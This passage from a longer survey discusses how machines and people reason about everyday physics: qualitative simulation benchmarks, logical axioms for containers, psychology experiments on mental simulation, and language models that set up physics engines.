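Strict marking accounts for much of the low score on sequences of events, because each of those items required 32 judgments. It explains less of the score in the last row, where each item had only four claims, usually two true and two false. Someone who guessed two of each would get all four right one time in six, or about 17 per cent, which is within GPT-5.5's 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.8 to 34.8. The model did better than guessing on individual claims, but it was weakest on the "in every case" conclusions that a qualitative simulator is best at proving.

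The prompts for those items already listed every possible transition, so the model had to search the list for a counterexample rather than work out the mechanism's behaviour. One mechanism had 3,888 transitions. A short program can search such a list reliably, but a person working without notes would probably make mistakes. Gusicuma and Freitas did not let the models run programs, requested low reasoning effort where a model had that setting, and capped each output at 20,000 tokens. A conventional program that read the same prompts got every item right. It used the benchmark's own rules, so its score shows that the prompts contained enough information but is not an independent check of the answers.

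The results are good evidence that GPT-5.5, answering directly under these conditions, could not be trusted with long formal derivations. They do not show how well it would have done if it could write and run code, or how later models such as GPT-6 Astra would do.

These results also reveal little about everyday questions. The prompts supplied all the rules in a formal notation, and the ones that Gusicuma and Freitas reproduce are about 9,000 to 18,000 tokens long. Someone who asks whether a bath will overflow supplies no rules, so the reasoner has to know that a fuller tub drains faster and that the tap's flow is roughly constant. After that, only a few short steps remain. A language model could be good at recalling such facts but bad at checking thousands of transitions. In that case it could write the rules and leave the derivation to a program like QSIM, much as the model in Wong and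 colleagues' experiments wrote probabilistic programs for other software to run.

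## Logical reasoning from general rules about objects and containers

Whether a shirt is still in a suitcase depends on how the two are arranged in space rather than on an amount that rises or falls, so signs and orderings are of little use in working it out. Symbolic reasoning deals with such questions by logically deriving the answers from general rules about objects and space.

### Naive physics

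In the Naive Physics Manifesto (1978), Patrick Hayes proposed that researchers write down all of naive physics as axioms, statements that a reasoner accepts without proof. Naive physics is what people know about the everyday physical world without having studied it. The axioms had to cover the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail, link each concept to others through many facts, and fit within a single framework. Hayes expected the concepts to form clusters, such as support, liquids, and inside and outside. Each member of a committee would formalize one cluster, and the committee would meet from time to time to fit the results together.

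Hayes preferred to write the axioms in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some of the things in a domain. For example, the fact that solid objects do not share space becomes:

For every time t and all objects p and q, if p ≠ q, then place(t, p) does not overlap place(t, q).

Hayes used logic to describe the knowledge, but a program did not have to store it in that form. He wanted to postpone programming until the description was largely complete, because the compromises needed to make a program run can distort the knowledge it is meant to represent.

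The committee never met, and later researchers mostly worked on microworlds, which are small, deliberately simplified domains. They looked for axioms that would justify particular commonsense conclusions. Davis's *Pouring Liquids* (2010) gives axioms for proving that someone can pour a liquid from one container into another, given only a qualitative description of the containers' shapes and motions.

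### A theory of containers

Davis and Marcus chose containers as their main test of the method because people reason about them successfully while knowing almost none of the details. They call this reasoning from "radically incomplete information". *Reasoning from Radically Incomplete Information* (Davis, Marcus and Chen, 2013) sets out a first version of the theory. *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information* (Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, 2017) gives a fuller one, with 72 axioms and 78 definitions.

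A closed container can be made of almost anything that keeps its shape well enough to prevent holes from opening. Part of its wall can even be liquid, as when an upside-down cup in a basin of water traps an insect. It must have a cavity, which the 2017 theory defines as a bounded, connected region of space that does not overlap the object and cannot be extended without running into it. For example, the space inside a jar is a cavity only when the jar is sealed, because otherwise the space continues through the mouth into the room.

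Let B be a container, X its contents, and a and b an earlier and a later time. Five premises are enough to prove that X stays inside:

1. X is inside a cavity of B at time a.
2. B stays closed from a to b.
3. B stays intact from a to b, so no hole opens in it.
4. X moves continuously, without jumping from one place to another.
5. B is impenetrable to X, so the two never occupy the same space.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

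1. By premises 2 and 3, the cavity lasts from a to b. It may move and change shape along with B, but the only way out of it is through the material of B.
2. Suppose that X is not wholly inside the cavity at time b.
3. X started inside the cavity (premise 1) and moved continuously (premise 4), so it must have crossed the boundary at some time between a and b.
4. The boundary consists of B's material all the way round, so at that time part of X was in the same place as part of B.
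5. Premise 5 rules this out. The supposition is therefore false, and X is still inside at time b.

The 2017 version replaces premises 2 and 3 with the single assumption that B is rigid, since a rigid object keeps any cavity it has. This assumption suits a steel box but not a suitcase that gets battered in transit. For flexible containers, the theory has a more general axiom about cavities that no object can leave except by passing through the container itself.

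### The box, the eel and the suitcase

The same proof applies to three of Davis and Marcus's examples: a closed box of objects that someone shakes violently, an eel in a closed fish tank, and the lost suitcase. The table compares what a full simulation of each example would require with what the rule requires.

| Example | Needed for a full simulation | Needed for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shaken box | The shape, weight and position of every object, and the exact motion of the box | The lid stays on and the walls hold |
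| Eel in a tank | How eels swim, what this eel will do, and how the water moves | The lid stays on and the eel cannot pass through the glass |
| Lost suitcase | Every drop, conveyor belt and flight over three days | The suitcase stays closed and the shirt cannot pass through its walls |

The list for the box can get very long. Davis and colleagues give the example of a can half full of sand. If the can holds 330 millilitres and the grains are half a millimetre across, there are about 1.5 million of them, and a full simulation would need a starting position for each one. The proof includes neither these positions nor the number of grains.

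Davis and Marcus point out that a program that doesn't know how an eel swims would have to sample from random ways it might swim, and they consider this implausible. People need even less knowledge to follow a story. In one from the container papers, Wendy traps a beetle in a cup with her hand, carries it outside and dumps it on the lawn. A reader can follow this without knowing whether a beetle is an insect, a worm or a small jellyfish.

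A simulation could keep the eel in the tank without modelling it realistically. Physics engines are built to stop solid objects passing through each other, so even a crude jointed tube that wriggles at random would stay inside, and a few such runs might convince most people. But it would stay inside only because the programmer has already built premise 5 into the engine. The wriggling adds nothing to the answer, and it creates opportunities for numerical errors like the one that threw a simulated can out of its basket.

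The proof also remains valid no matter what information is added. If the box contains fifty oddly shaped objects of unknown material, the same five steps still hold, although a program might take longer to find them among the extra facts. Logicians call this kind of reasoning monotonic because a new fact never overturns a valid conclusion. Probabilistic reasoning lacks this property, since any new fact might change the odds.

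### Other questions with the same proof

A reasoner can also use the logical connection between the premises and the conclusion to answer questions that are not predictions. Suppose the traveller opens the suitcase in Dallas and finds no shirt. If the suitcase stayed closed and intact, the shirt was never in it, but if the traveller did pack the shirt, somebody must have opened the suitcase or made a hole in it. A physics engine could reach these conclusions only by simulating different histories and comparing the results.

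One of the five sample inferences in the 2017 paper is from an outcome to an earlier event. An object is in a box with a lid, and the agent (the person or robot that moves things) is outside. Later the object is somewhere else, although the box has not moved. The lid must therefore have moved, because otherwise the box and lid would have kept the agent away from the object, and nothing else in this microworld could have moved it.

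The same axioms cover containers that are partly imaginary. The water in a covered kettle can come out only through the spout, because a cork in the spout would make the kettle a closed container. Similarly, a ball surrounded by walls and a red patch of floor must touch the red patch before it can reach a green one outside. Davis and Marcus cite an experiment in which people answered questions like this sooner than a simulation model predicted.

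### Testing the rule

In each of the following cases, a premise of the proof fails. The case is therefore not a counterexample, but the reasoner needs further knowledge to reach an answer.

| Case | Premise that fails | What else the reasoner must know |
|---|---|---|
| A cage or a sieve | Closed | Whether the contents can fit or squeeze through the holes |
| A box without a lid | Closed | Whether the contents can fly, jump or climb out |
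| A gorilla in a balsa-wood cage | Intact | How strong the gorilla and the wood are |
| Water in a paper bag | Impenetrable, and soon intact | Whether the material absorbs the liquid |

Holes in containers are more common than they seem. Air can pass between the teeth of a suitcase's zip, so by the strict definition most suitcases have no cavity and are not closed containers. A shirt stays inside because it cannot get through the gaps. A program can decide whether a rigid ball will fit through a round hole by comparing their diameters, but to decide whether an eel can escape through a crack in a lid, it needs a theory of how far eels can squeeze.

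For open containers, the 2017 theory has a separate axiom. If the agent moves an upright open container and keeps it upright, the objects in it stay there. Davis and colleagues accept that this has exceptions, and a short calculation gives an idea of when they arise. If a box moves upwards at speed v and stops abruptly, a loose ball on its floor keeps going and rises by v²/2g. In a box with sides 20 centimetres high, the ball stays below the rim as long as v is less than

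√(2 × 9.8 × 0.2) ≈ 2 metres per second.

Most people carry a box more gently than that, but someone shaking it hard might not. The calculation again requires a number and some physics, but it still doesn't require a trajectory.

The premises can also be hard to establish. The traveller saw the suitcase locked before the flight and again in Dallas, but not in between. Someone with a key could have opened it, taken the shirt and locked it again. Davis and Marcus write that if the suitcase is still locked, "you can be sure" that the shirt is inside. The proof justifies this certainty only if the suitcase stayed closed, which depends on what people did as well as on physics.

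### How exceptions multiply

Premise 5 depends on both the container's material and its contents. If a household had 20 kinds of container material and 30 kinds of contents, there would be 600 pairs to consider. A general rule, such as that water soaks through paper, covers many pairs at once. But waxed paper is an exception to this rule, and very hot water is an exception to the exception because it melts the wax. Time also matters, since a paper bag may hold water long enough for someone to carry it to the sink.

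Anyone with a little imagination can think of a new circumstance in which a generally true statement about the world would fail. John McCarthy, whose earlier work inspired Hayes's proposal, called this the qualification problem. One response is to write every exception into the premises. This keeps the rule true but makes it hard to apply, because the reasoner must check that no exception applies before drawing a conclusion.

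The alternative is to treat the rule as a default. A program assumes that a container is sound unless it has evidence to the contrary, and withdraws the conclusion if such evidence turns up later. This is closer to what people seem to do with suitcases. But this reasoning is not monotonic, so the program has to check each new fact against its earlier assumptions and loses one of the main advantages of proof over simulation.

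Even without exceptions, axioms need careful wording. If a ring is in a closed purse and the purse is in a closed, rigid safe, the ring will stay in the safe. This inference may not hold if the inner container is open. For example, a bowl could have a hollow wall with a thinner bowl sealed inside it. A marble lying in the middle is in the thinner bowl, and the thinner bowl is in a closed cavity, but anyone can pick the marble up.

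### The cost of writing axioms

Davis and colleagues spent about three person-months on roughly 150 axioms and definitions. They estimate that at this rate 200,000 axioms would take 250 person-years, although their own figures give about 330. They compare this with the work of biologists, who have identified about 1.5 million animal species. If each took at least a week, as they suppose, that comes to about 29,000 person-years. On this comparison the project is large but not absurd. But nobody knows how much of common sense 200,000 axioms would cover, and the time per axiom could rise because each new one has to fit with more existing ones.

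Checking the axioms took months as well. The researchers wrote out proofs of their five sample inferences and verified them with the theorem prover SPASS, a program that searches for logical proofs. They had hoped to give it large chunks at a time, but their proofs had so many gaps that they often had to run SPASS separately for each step. SPASS was therefore filling in small steps of proofs that people had designed, which is much easier than finding a whole proof unaided. In the process, the researchers found about half a dozen mistakes in the axioms. Most were trivial, such as a wrong variable, but fixing one required another axiom.

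The longest proof shows that when an agent puts a small object into an open box and withdraws its hand, the object ends up in the box. It starts from 13 premises and takes 300 steps, most of which establish that things not involved in the action stayed as they were. This is the frame problem again, which first arose in logical reasoning about actions. Davis and colleagues reply that a working system would store many intermediate results instead of proving them afresh, and that a full record of what a physics engine does in the same scene would look just as unwieldy. Both points are reasonable, but physics engines are already available to download, while Davis and colleagues describe their own approach in the 2017 paper as "complex, highly incomplete, unimplemented, and untested".

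In *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, Zeng and Davis (2022) later implemented a small container reasoner in Prolog, a language in which a program consists largely of logical rules. The reasoner draws valid conclusions even when a scene's description may leave out objects or events, but it works only in what they call a toy microworld.

### Coverage and results

The 2017 theory omits a great deal, including cutting objects up and gluing them together, and it handles liquids poorly. It also has no account of momentum, so it cannot deal with a ball that flies out of a gap to the right and therefore never reaches a target on the left. Davis and colleagues say that adding a useful qualitative theory of momentum would be a substantial project. The axioms also do not specify what makes an object stable, so they allow a cup to rest in mid-air.

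Container rules also give no quantities. We can infer from them that the sand is still in the can but not how it has settled, and that the jam is still in the suitcase but not whether the jar has broken. Predicting how long a wet paper bag will last requires a measurement or a model of wet paper. For such questions, even a rough simulation is more useful than a proof that the contents are still inside.

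The container axioms apply to cases that would require many different simulations. A physics engine needs a new physical model for each type of robot, person or animal that handles objects, whereas the axioms apply to all of them without change. Davis and colleagues also argue that engines look simpler than the axioms only because they are familiar, and that a complete description of a modern engine would be many times longer than their paper.

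Practical results are the strongest evidence against the programme. Davis and Marcus concede that rule-based systems have had only limited success in physical reasoning, with few practical applications. Davis, who contributed many of the challenge problems on Commonsense Reasoning, a website for researchers in the field, suggested that very few of them could be solved without considerable simplification. In the subtitle of *Automated Commonsense Spatial Reasoning*, Bennett and Cohn call the subject "still a huge challenge".

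Davis and colleagues suggest that physics engines may be ahead of logical theories largely because of historical accident. The engines had paying users in games and engineering, while logical theories of containers had none. But by 2017 researchers had been working on naive physics for almost forty years, and its slow progress probably also reflects how hard it is to write good axioms.

### Language models as a source of axioms

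In 2017, Davis and colleagues described four ways to obtain axioms: experts could write them, a crowd of non-experts could write them, machines could learn them from text, or machines could learn them from video and direct interaction with the world. They considered learning from text "highly limited". Language models have since made it much more promising, because they can generate everyday rules on request.

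A theorem prover could then carry out the derivations, as QSIM could for qualitative rules. Wong and colleagues' experiments give this division of labour some indirect support, but they did not involve axioms about containers. The difficulties with waxed paper and hollow bowls suggest that such axioms would need careful checking.

A theorem prover can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true of real containers. For example, given the axiom that whatever is in a container stays there, a prover can correctly derive that water stays in a sieve. Contradictory axioms are worse, because in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

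Proving that a set of axioms is consistent may not be very informative. The usual method is to describe a world in which every axiom holds. Davis and colleagues found that theirs all hold in a world that contains an agent but no moments of time. They also described more sensible worlds, including one in which a box, its contents and the agent never move. They wanted to guarantee that the axioms would be consistent with any reasonable scene, but they could not say exactly what counts as reasonable. Until someone can, one practical check on axioms from a language model is to apply them to cases where people already know the answer, such as the sieve, the paper bag and the gorilla.

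## Whether people reason about objects by mental simulation

Psychologists disagree about how people answer unfamiliar physical questions. This matters for AI because people are the best existing example of commonsense physical reasoning. If they do most of it with an approximate mental physics engine, then simulation can handle much of this reasoning despite the difficulties with contact, missing information and irrelevant detail. If they mostly use other methods, the case for simulation loses one of its main arguments. Neither answer would settle how to build a machine, because a machine does not have to reason as people do.

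### Block towers

The best-known evidence for a mental physics engine comes from people's judgments about towers of toy blocks. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed 13 people 60 towers, each made of ten randomly stacked blocks. People rated on a seven-point scale whether each tower would fall, and then saw what happened to it. They rated every tower six times.

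The researchers compared these ratings with a Monte Carlo simulation in the physics engine ODE. Each run shifts every block by a random error, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the block's shorter side, to represent imprecise perception. It also adds a random push about as strong as a light tap. The model's output is the average share of blocks that fall.

The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, but only 0.64 without the random errors and pushes. The squares of these correlations give the share of the variation between towers that the model accounts for, about 85 per cent with the randomness and 41 per cent without it. People were right about whether a tower would fall only 66 per cent of the time, so the noisy model matched their mistakes as well as their correct answers.

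Noise can make the model judge a stable tower unstable. Suppose a block one unit wide rests on another of the same width, with its centre 0.4 units to one side. The edge of the lower block is 0.5 units from its middle, so the upper block stays up with 0.1 units to spare. If the model shifts each block by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in their relative position has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, and the upper block falls in about 36 per cent of runs. A ten-block tower has nine joints, and if most of them are barely balanced, the tower will fall in nearly every run. The experiment included a delicately balanced tower that would actually stand, and people rated it among the least stable, as the model predicted.

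Battaglia and colleagues suggest that people may need only one or a few mental runs per judgment. They also tested the model on four more tasks, in which people judged, for example, which way a tower would fall, or whether more red or green blocks would drop off a table after a bump. They kept the settings from the earlier tasks unless a new task affected them. This is the strongest part of their case, because a rule such as "tall towers fall" can't answer most of the other questions. But Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* that when the question was how far the blocks would fall, a rule based on height explained people's judgments better than simulation did.

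### Evidence from imagining and from timing

Davis and Marcus object that experiments like these record almost nothing except people's answers, and different methods can give the same answers. Someone could predict a pendulum's position by stepping through its motion or by using a formula, and the answer alone would not show which method they used.

Some older experiments test the reasoning process more directly. Daniel Schwartz asked people to compare a narrow glass and a wide one of the same height, filled to the same level, and say which would have to tilt further before water poured out. Of 20 people who answered without imagining the glasses, 19 were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

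The right answer follows from a little geometry. When a straight-sided glass of width w tilts by an angle θ, the water reaches the rim when

tan θ = 2 × (gap between water and rim) / w

as long as water still covers the bottom. With a gap of two centimetres, a glass four centimetres wide pours at 45 degrees and one eight centimetres wide at about 27. Few people could derive this, so imagining the motion seems to give them access to knowledge that they cannot state.

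Schwartz and John Black also timed people judging whether marks on two meshed gears would meet. People can picture the gears turning, which should take longer the further the gears have to turn, or compare the distances along the two rims, which should take about the same time for any angle. The times largely fitted these expectations. Realistic drawings encouraged people to picture the motion, while schematic ones encouraged them to compare distances. So the same people can have both methods available for one problem, and the look of a drawing can affect which one they use.

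### Errors that noise does not explain

Noisy perception explains why people misjudge a delicate tower, but many mistakes are too large and too consistent for noise to explain. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) lists eight kinds of these mistakes, including errors about wheels, mirrors and balance beams.

A balance beam tips towards the side on which weight times distance from the pivot is greater. Suppose three equal weights hang two units to the left and two hang four units to the right. The products are 6 and 8, so the beam tips to the right. Someone who compares only the number of weights will expect it to tip to the left. A person could make the same mistake through poor perception only by seeing a distance of four units as less than three. Davis and colleagues add that a balance beam is a kind of tower. Battaglia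 and colleagues' random stacking procedure would occasionally build one, so an engine that handles towers should handle beams too.

People's success can also depend on how they have to answer. Kevin Smith, Peter Battaglia and Edward Vul asked people where a pendulum's bob goes when its string is cut in mid-swing. A bob released at the end of the swing is momentarily still, so it drops straight down, while one released at the bottom is moving sideways, so it follows a curve. People who had to draw the path did very badly, and often got even its general shape wrong. They were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the bob, although the physics was the same.

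Defenders of the mental engine can plausibly say that people use it to catch things and use some worse method to draw diagrams. But people may not need an engine to catch things with a bucket either. According to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recent experiments suggest that people make some physical inferences through an efficient but inflexible link between what they see and what they do. Davis and colleagues argue that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone can say which problems people use the engine to solve.

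They also object to the choice of problems. Battaglia and colleagues open with everyday judgments, such as whether a stack of dishes will topple, a branch will hold a child or a grocery bag will tear. Researchers have studied hardly any of these, working mostly on neat blocks, colliding balls and discs that attract each other at a distance, which suit physics engines well.

A program with a good physics engine would solve balance beam problems correctly. Human errors on these problems therefore weaken the argument that simulation must be enough for machines because it is enough for people, but they are not evidence that simulation fails for machines.

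### Three commitments

*Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, by Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues including Ernest Davis (2019), identifies and tests three claims that follow from any theory in which people repeatedly simulate a scene, whatever the details of the simulation engine.

| Commitment | Why simulation requires it | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object persistence | Losing an object would change what happens to the others | Pick the picture that shows how a ten-block tower really collapsed | 45% right (guessing: 25%) |
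| Temporal consistency | All objects move forward by the same time step, so events keep their order | Say which of two separate chains of events will finish first | 40% right (guessing: 50%) |
| Probabilistic coherence | Two events cannot both occur in more runs than one of them does | Estimate the chance of one event, and of that event together with another | Both together rated 7 points likelier |

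In the first task, 100 people chose among four pictures of collapsed towers. Three were impossible because, for instance, a block was missing or had changed colour or size. People did best when three blocks were missing, but were still right only 69 per cent of the time. When the wrong pictures contained an extra block, people did no better than guessing.

This result is striking but hard to interpret. The original tower stayed on the screen, so participants could have ruled out pictures with a missing or extra block by counting, without predicting anything. They may have scored low partly because cluttered pictures are hard to compare. A mental engine might also track every block without making each one available for comparison with a picture. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but doubt it fits with people's success at other questions about towers.

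For the second task, the researchers designed misleading scenes. Two balls rolled down separate ramps, for example, and the one that would land second was moving faster or had got further when the video stopped. They argue that if people simulate, no such scene should fool them as long as the paths are clear. That seems too strong, because an engine that consistently rolled balls too fast down certain slopes could get the order wrong more often than not. The result does rule out an accurate engine with only random noise, since random timing errors would at worst reduce people to guessing. When asked how they had answered, 35 of the 60 people described rules, and only 8 described simulating or picturing the scene.

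*Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) adds that the three commitments seem to conflict with what psychologists know about thinking in general. For instance, people can keep only a few items in mind at once, but an engine has to update all ten blocks at every step.

### The conjunction fallacy

The third commitment gives the cleanest test because it depends only on counting. If a ball gets hit and then lands on grass in 45 of 100 imagined runs, it lands on grass in at least 45 of them. In general,

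P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous with a description of Linda, a woman concerned with social justice. Of the people who read it, 85 per cent thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery et al., 2020) reports the conjunction fallacy in physical judgments. Sixty people watched short videos in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. Each video stopped before the two could meet. On average, people gave a 37.4 per cent chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, but a 44.7 per cent chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. They answered the two questions about each scene at different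 times, and few noticed that scenes repeated.

Running only a few mental simulations would not explain this. Each estimate would be rough, but the errors would go in both directions, so the average estimate for both events happening should still not exceed the average for one. Misreading the question is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap stayed at about 7 points when the researchers tried three wordings with another 180 people, including "How likely is it that both will happen".

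A third experiment tested other scenes and found gaps of 10.1 points for two balls flying towards a bucket, 3.7 for a ball that might bounce off a board into a tube, and 4.8 for a still picture of a tower with one block of unknown weight. The researchers chose these scenes after trying out several kinds, so the figures do not measure how common the fallacy is in everyday physical reasoning. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* also reports the fallacy in some new set-ups.

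Errors about moving objects seem to have a different cause from errors on the Linda problem. In follow-up work, people who made large errors on the Linda problem also tended to make them about dice, but not about moving objects.

### Simulating only part of a scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accept the finding and offer a physical explanation. The question about the grass does not mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave it out of their simulation, in which the sphere then drops straight into the hole. The longer question mentions the cannonball, so they include it.

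Let h be the chance that the cannonball hits the sphere, g₁ the chance of the sphere landing on grass after a hit, and g₀ the chance of it doing so without one. Let s be the chance that a person simulates the cannonball when the question does not mention it. The model's two estimates are

hit and grass: h · g₁

grass: s · [h · g₁ + (1 − h) · g₀] + (1 − s) · g₀

Suppose the sphere starts above the hole, with h = 0.8, g₁ = 0.7 and g₀ = 0.05. The estimate for both events together is 56 per cent. A person who always simulates the cannonball gives 57 per cent for the grass alone, which is coherent. With s = 0.87, the average estimate for the grass falls to 50 per cent, and the fallacy appears. If the sphere starts above the grass instead, with g₁ = 0.9 and g₀ = 0.95, the fallacy disappears because the estimates are 72 per cent for both events together and 92 per cent for the grass alone.

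The model therefore predicts in which scenes people will commit the fallacy. Bass and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and tested 60 new people on 15 scenes, with five starting positions for the sphere and three paths for the cannonball. Across all the scenes, people rated both events together 5.9 points less likely than the grass alone, as they should. In the scenes most like the original ones, they rated both events together 9.0 points more likely. The best value of s was 0.87, and the model's predicted gaps had a correlation of 0.91 with the gaps in people's ratings.

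These predictions were risky, and most came true. But the fit is looser than the correlation suggests. The model's typical error was 13 points, larger than the fallacy itself, and people committed the fallacy at two starting positions where the model predicted little or none.

A more basic problem is that Bass and colleagues asked people to estimate h, g₁ and g₀, instead of computing them with a physics engine, and put the answers into the formula. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook objects a question does not mention. It is weak evidence that people simulate the rest of the scene, because someone who made the three estimates by rules or from memory would fit the formula equally well.

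The theory also needs a way to predict what people will leave out of other scenes, a question Bass and colleagues set aside. In this experiment, the wording of the question determined what people left out. The model that adds obstacles as a simulated ball gets near them offers another rule, but only for scenes with one moving object. Neither rule obviously explains the fallacy about the still tower, where every block matters and the longer question adds a fact about a block's weight. Researchers can derive risky predictions from partial simulation once they have specified what people omit. Otherwise, a defender could explain almost any error by supposing that people left something out.

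### Switching between simulation and rules

Many researchers now think people combine simulation with simpler methods. Li, Ma and colleagues tried to find the point at which people switch between the two. They showed students pictures of cups containing marbles and asked how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The 54 pictures varied the shape of the cup, the shape and size of the marbles, and how full the cup was. The analysis covered 42 students.

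Students overestimated small angles by 7.8 degrees on average and underestimated angles above about 65 degrees by 9.9. The researchers' model uses 30 noisy runs of a physics engine when the marbles fall out within 68.2 degrees. Beyond that limit, it uses a linear rule that adds fixed contributions from the four features of the picture. The table compares the combined model with each method alone.

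| Model | Correlation with students' answers | Typical error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics engine with noise | 0.77 | 17.5 |
| Linear rule | 0.73 | 12.1 |
| Engine up to 68.2 degrees, then the rule | 0.83 | 10.0 |

The combined model fits best, but it also has more adjustable parameters, and Li and colleagues fitted them to all the data without holding any back for a test. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Students answered with a slider that ran from 0 to 135 degrees, with its midpoint at 67.5. Unsure people tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, which would make them overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones, with the switch from one to the other close to where the researchers found it.

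The model's rule for switching methods is also puzzling, because it depends on the angle at which the marbles fall out, which is the answer to the question. A person could not know that angle beforehand, but could start imagining the tilt and give up if nothing had happened after a while. Li and colleagues used the angle as a stand-in for time. Measuring how long people take might show whether they give up in this way.

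People may also mix the methods more finely than this, blending simulation with abstraction depending on the task and the state of the scene. Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, cite work by Felix Sosa, Samuel Gershman and Tomer Ullman (2025) as evidence for this.

### Simplified shapes

Game engines often draw an object in detail but calculate its collisions from a much simpler shape, and people may do something similar. Gizdov and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 178 people watched one polygon move towards another. The second polygon disappeared, and people pressed a key when they thought the two had met. They pressed it 31 milliseconds earlier on average when the moving polygon was heading for a notch than when it was heading for a bulge, although the true collision times were the same.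 In a separate task, 50 people were worse at noticing a small triangle added inside a notch than one added to a bulge. Both results suggest that people picture the shapes with their notches partly filled in.

People fill in the polygons only slightly. If they replaced each polygon with the shape a stretched rubber band would make around it, the difference in timing would be about 444 milliseconds, roughly 14 times what the experiment found. A standard image-processing operation that fills only narrow gaps came within 1.6 milliseconds of the difference measured in people, after the researchers adjusted it to fit.

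Gizdov and colleagues then asked how such shapes could arise without anyone designing them. They trained 16 image networks to mark exactly which parts of a picture belonged to an object. Early in training the networks filled in the notches too much, and by the end they filled them in too little. In between, all 16 passed through a stage where the effect on collision times matched people's, although none had trained on human judgments.

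These experiments are consistent with an approximate mental engine, but the results can be explained without one. Predicting when two shapes will meet takes only an outline and a steady speed, with no forces or bounces. The experiments bear more directly on the choice of idealization, which Davis and Marcus treat as a reasoning task in itself. If ordinary vision already supplies a simplified shape, it does part of that task before any reasoning starts. But the same simplification would work badly for judging whether a key fits a lock or a hook will catch on a rail, because the answer depends on the notch. People can answer those questions too, so they must have some way of recovering the detail.

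## Language models that build and run a physics engine

Before a physics engine can run, somebody has to decide which objects matter, what they are made of and what to measure. Somebody also has to supply a usable simplification of each object's shape, which people may get from ordinary vision. Davis and Marcus note that a few seconds of realistic effects in a disaster film can take several person-days to set up, and a complex scientific simulation several person-months.

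They also give an example in which the hard part is working out what to simulate. An encyclopedia passage explains that horned lizards have flattened bodies and a fringe of white scales, which hide their shadows. A program could simulate a lizard in the sun and find that it casts no visible shadow. But to understand the passage, the program must also infer that a shadow would reveal the lizard to a predator, which the passage never mentions. They call the reasoning needed to recognise that this simulation is relevant and set it up "much more complex than the simulation itself".

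In 2016 a programmer had to set up the simulation. Researchers have since handed more and more of this work to language models. This is consistent with the premise that setting up a simulation takes other kinds of reasoning, because the language model now does that reasoning. (Whether it does so by simulating something internally is a separate question.) But if a general-purpose model can set up simulations easily, the difficulty of setting them up is no longer a good reason to expect simulation to play only a small part in automated physical reasoning.

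### From templates to programs

*Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used a physics engine to help language models answer short textbook questions, such as which of two baseballs will land first if one is heavier. A small language model translated each question into a scene for the engine MuJoCo. The engine ran the scene, and a program added the result to the question as a hint for a larger language model. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, the hints raised accuracy by 34 percentage points on average across models of different sizes.

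People still did most of the set-up. Liu and colleagues wrote scene templates for each of 39 kinds of question and trained the translator on 200,000 examples generated from them. The templates turned "heavier" into masses of 10 and 1. This is safe when only one property differs, as in their sample questions. But if someone pulls sled X harder than sled Y, and X is also heavier, there isn't enough information to tell which sled accelerates faster. If a program used 10 and 1 for both the forces and the masses, the accelerations would be 10/10 and 1/1, and the simulation would show a tie.

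*LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2024) has the language model write the engine's input without templates for each question. A pusher strikes a tray of bottles and glasses, and the system must predict which will stay upright. It first gets a recording of similar objects in another arrangement. The language model writes a program containing its guesses for each type of object's friction, stiffness, damping and inertia. MuJoCo runs the program and measures how far the simulated objects stray from the recorded ones. The language model uses the error and its earlier guesses to try again, up to 30 times. A vision-language model reconstructs the new arrangement from pictures in a similar way.

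The first half of this procedure is system identification, but a language model replaces the usual numerical search. Because the program uses names such as "sliding friction", the model can use what it learned about friction in training when it revises a number. The table gives scores on 100 problems, based on the overlap between the predicted and actual sets of upright objects. CMA-ES is a standard search method that uses no knowledge of physics.

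| Source of physical parameters | Source of arrangement | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | GPT-4o | 59.7 |
| o1-mini | GPT-4o | 62.0 |
| o1-mini | GPT-4.1 | 66.0 |
| True values | GPT-4.1 | 68.3 |
| o1-mini | True arrangement | 77.5 |

Cherian and colleagues report an advantage of about 7 points over standard search, but that comparison also changes the vision model. When GPT-4o reconstructs the arrangement in both cases, the advantage is only 2.3 points, which is within the margins of error. Starting from the third row, supplying the true arrangement adds 11.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the true physical parameters, so the harder part of the set-up was working out which object stood where. Six people who tried the task scored 54.2 per cent.

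### What a video cannot reveal

System identification has a limit that a better search cannot remove, because different parameters can produce exactly the same motion. A block sliding on a level floor slows down at a rate of μg, whatever its mass. Collisions reveal only the ratio of two masses:

m₁ / m₂ = −(change in v₂) / (change in v₁)

Suppose a ball moving at 1 metre per second hits a resting ball, bounces back at 0.2 metres per second and sends the other off at 0.6. The ratio of the first ball's mass to the second's is 0.6/1.2, so the first has half the mass of the second. They could weigh 10 and 20 grams or 1 and 2 kilograms, and the video would look the same.

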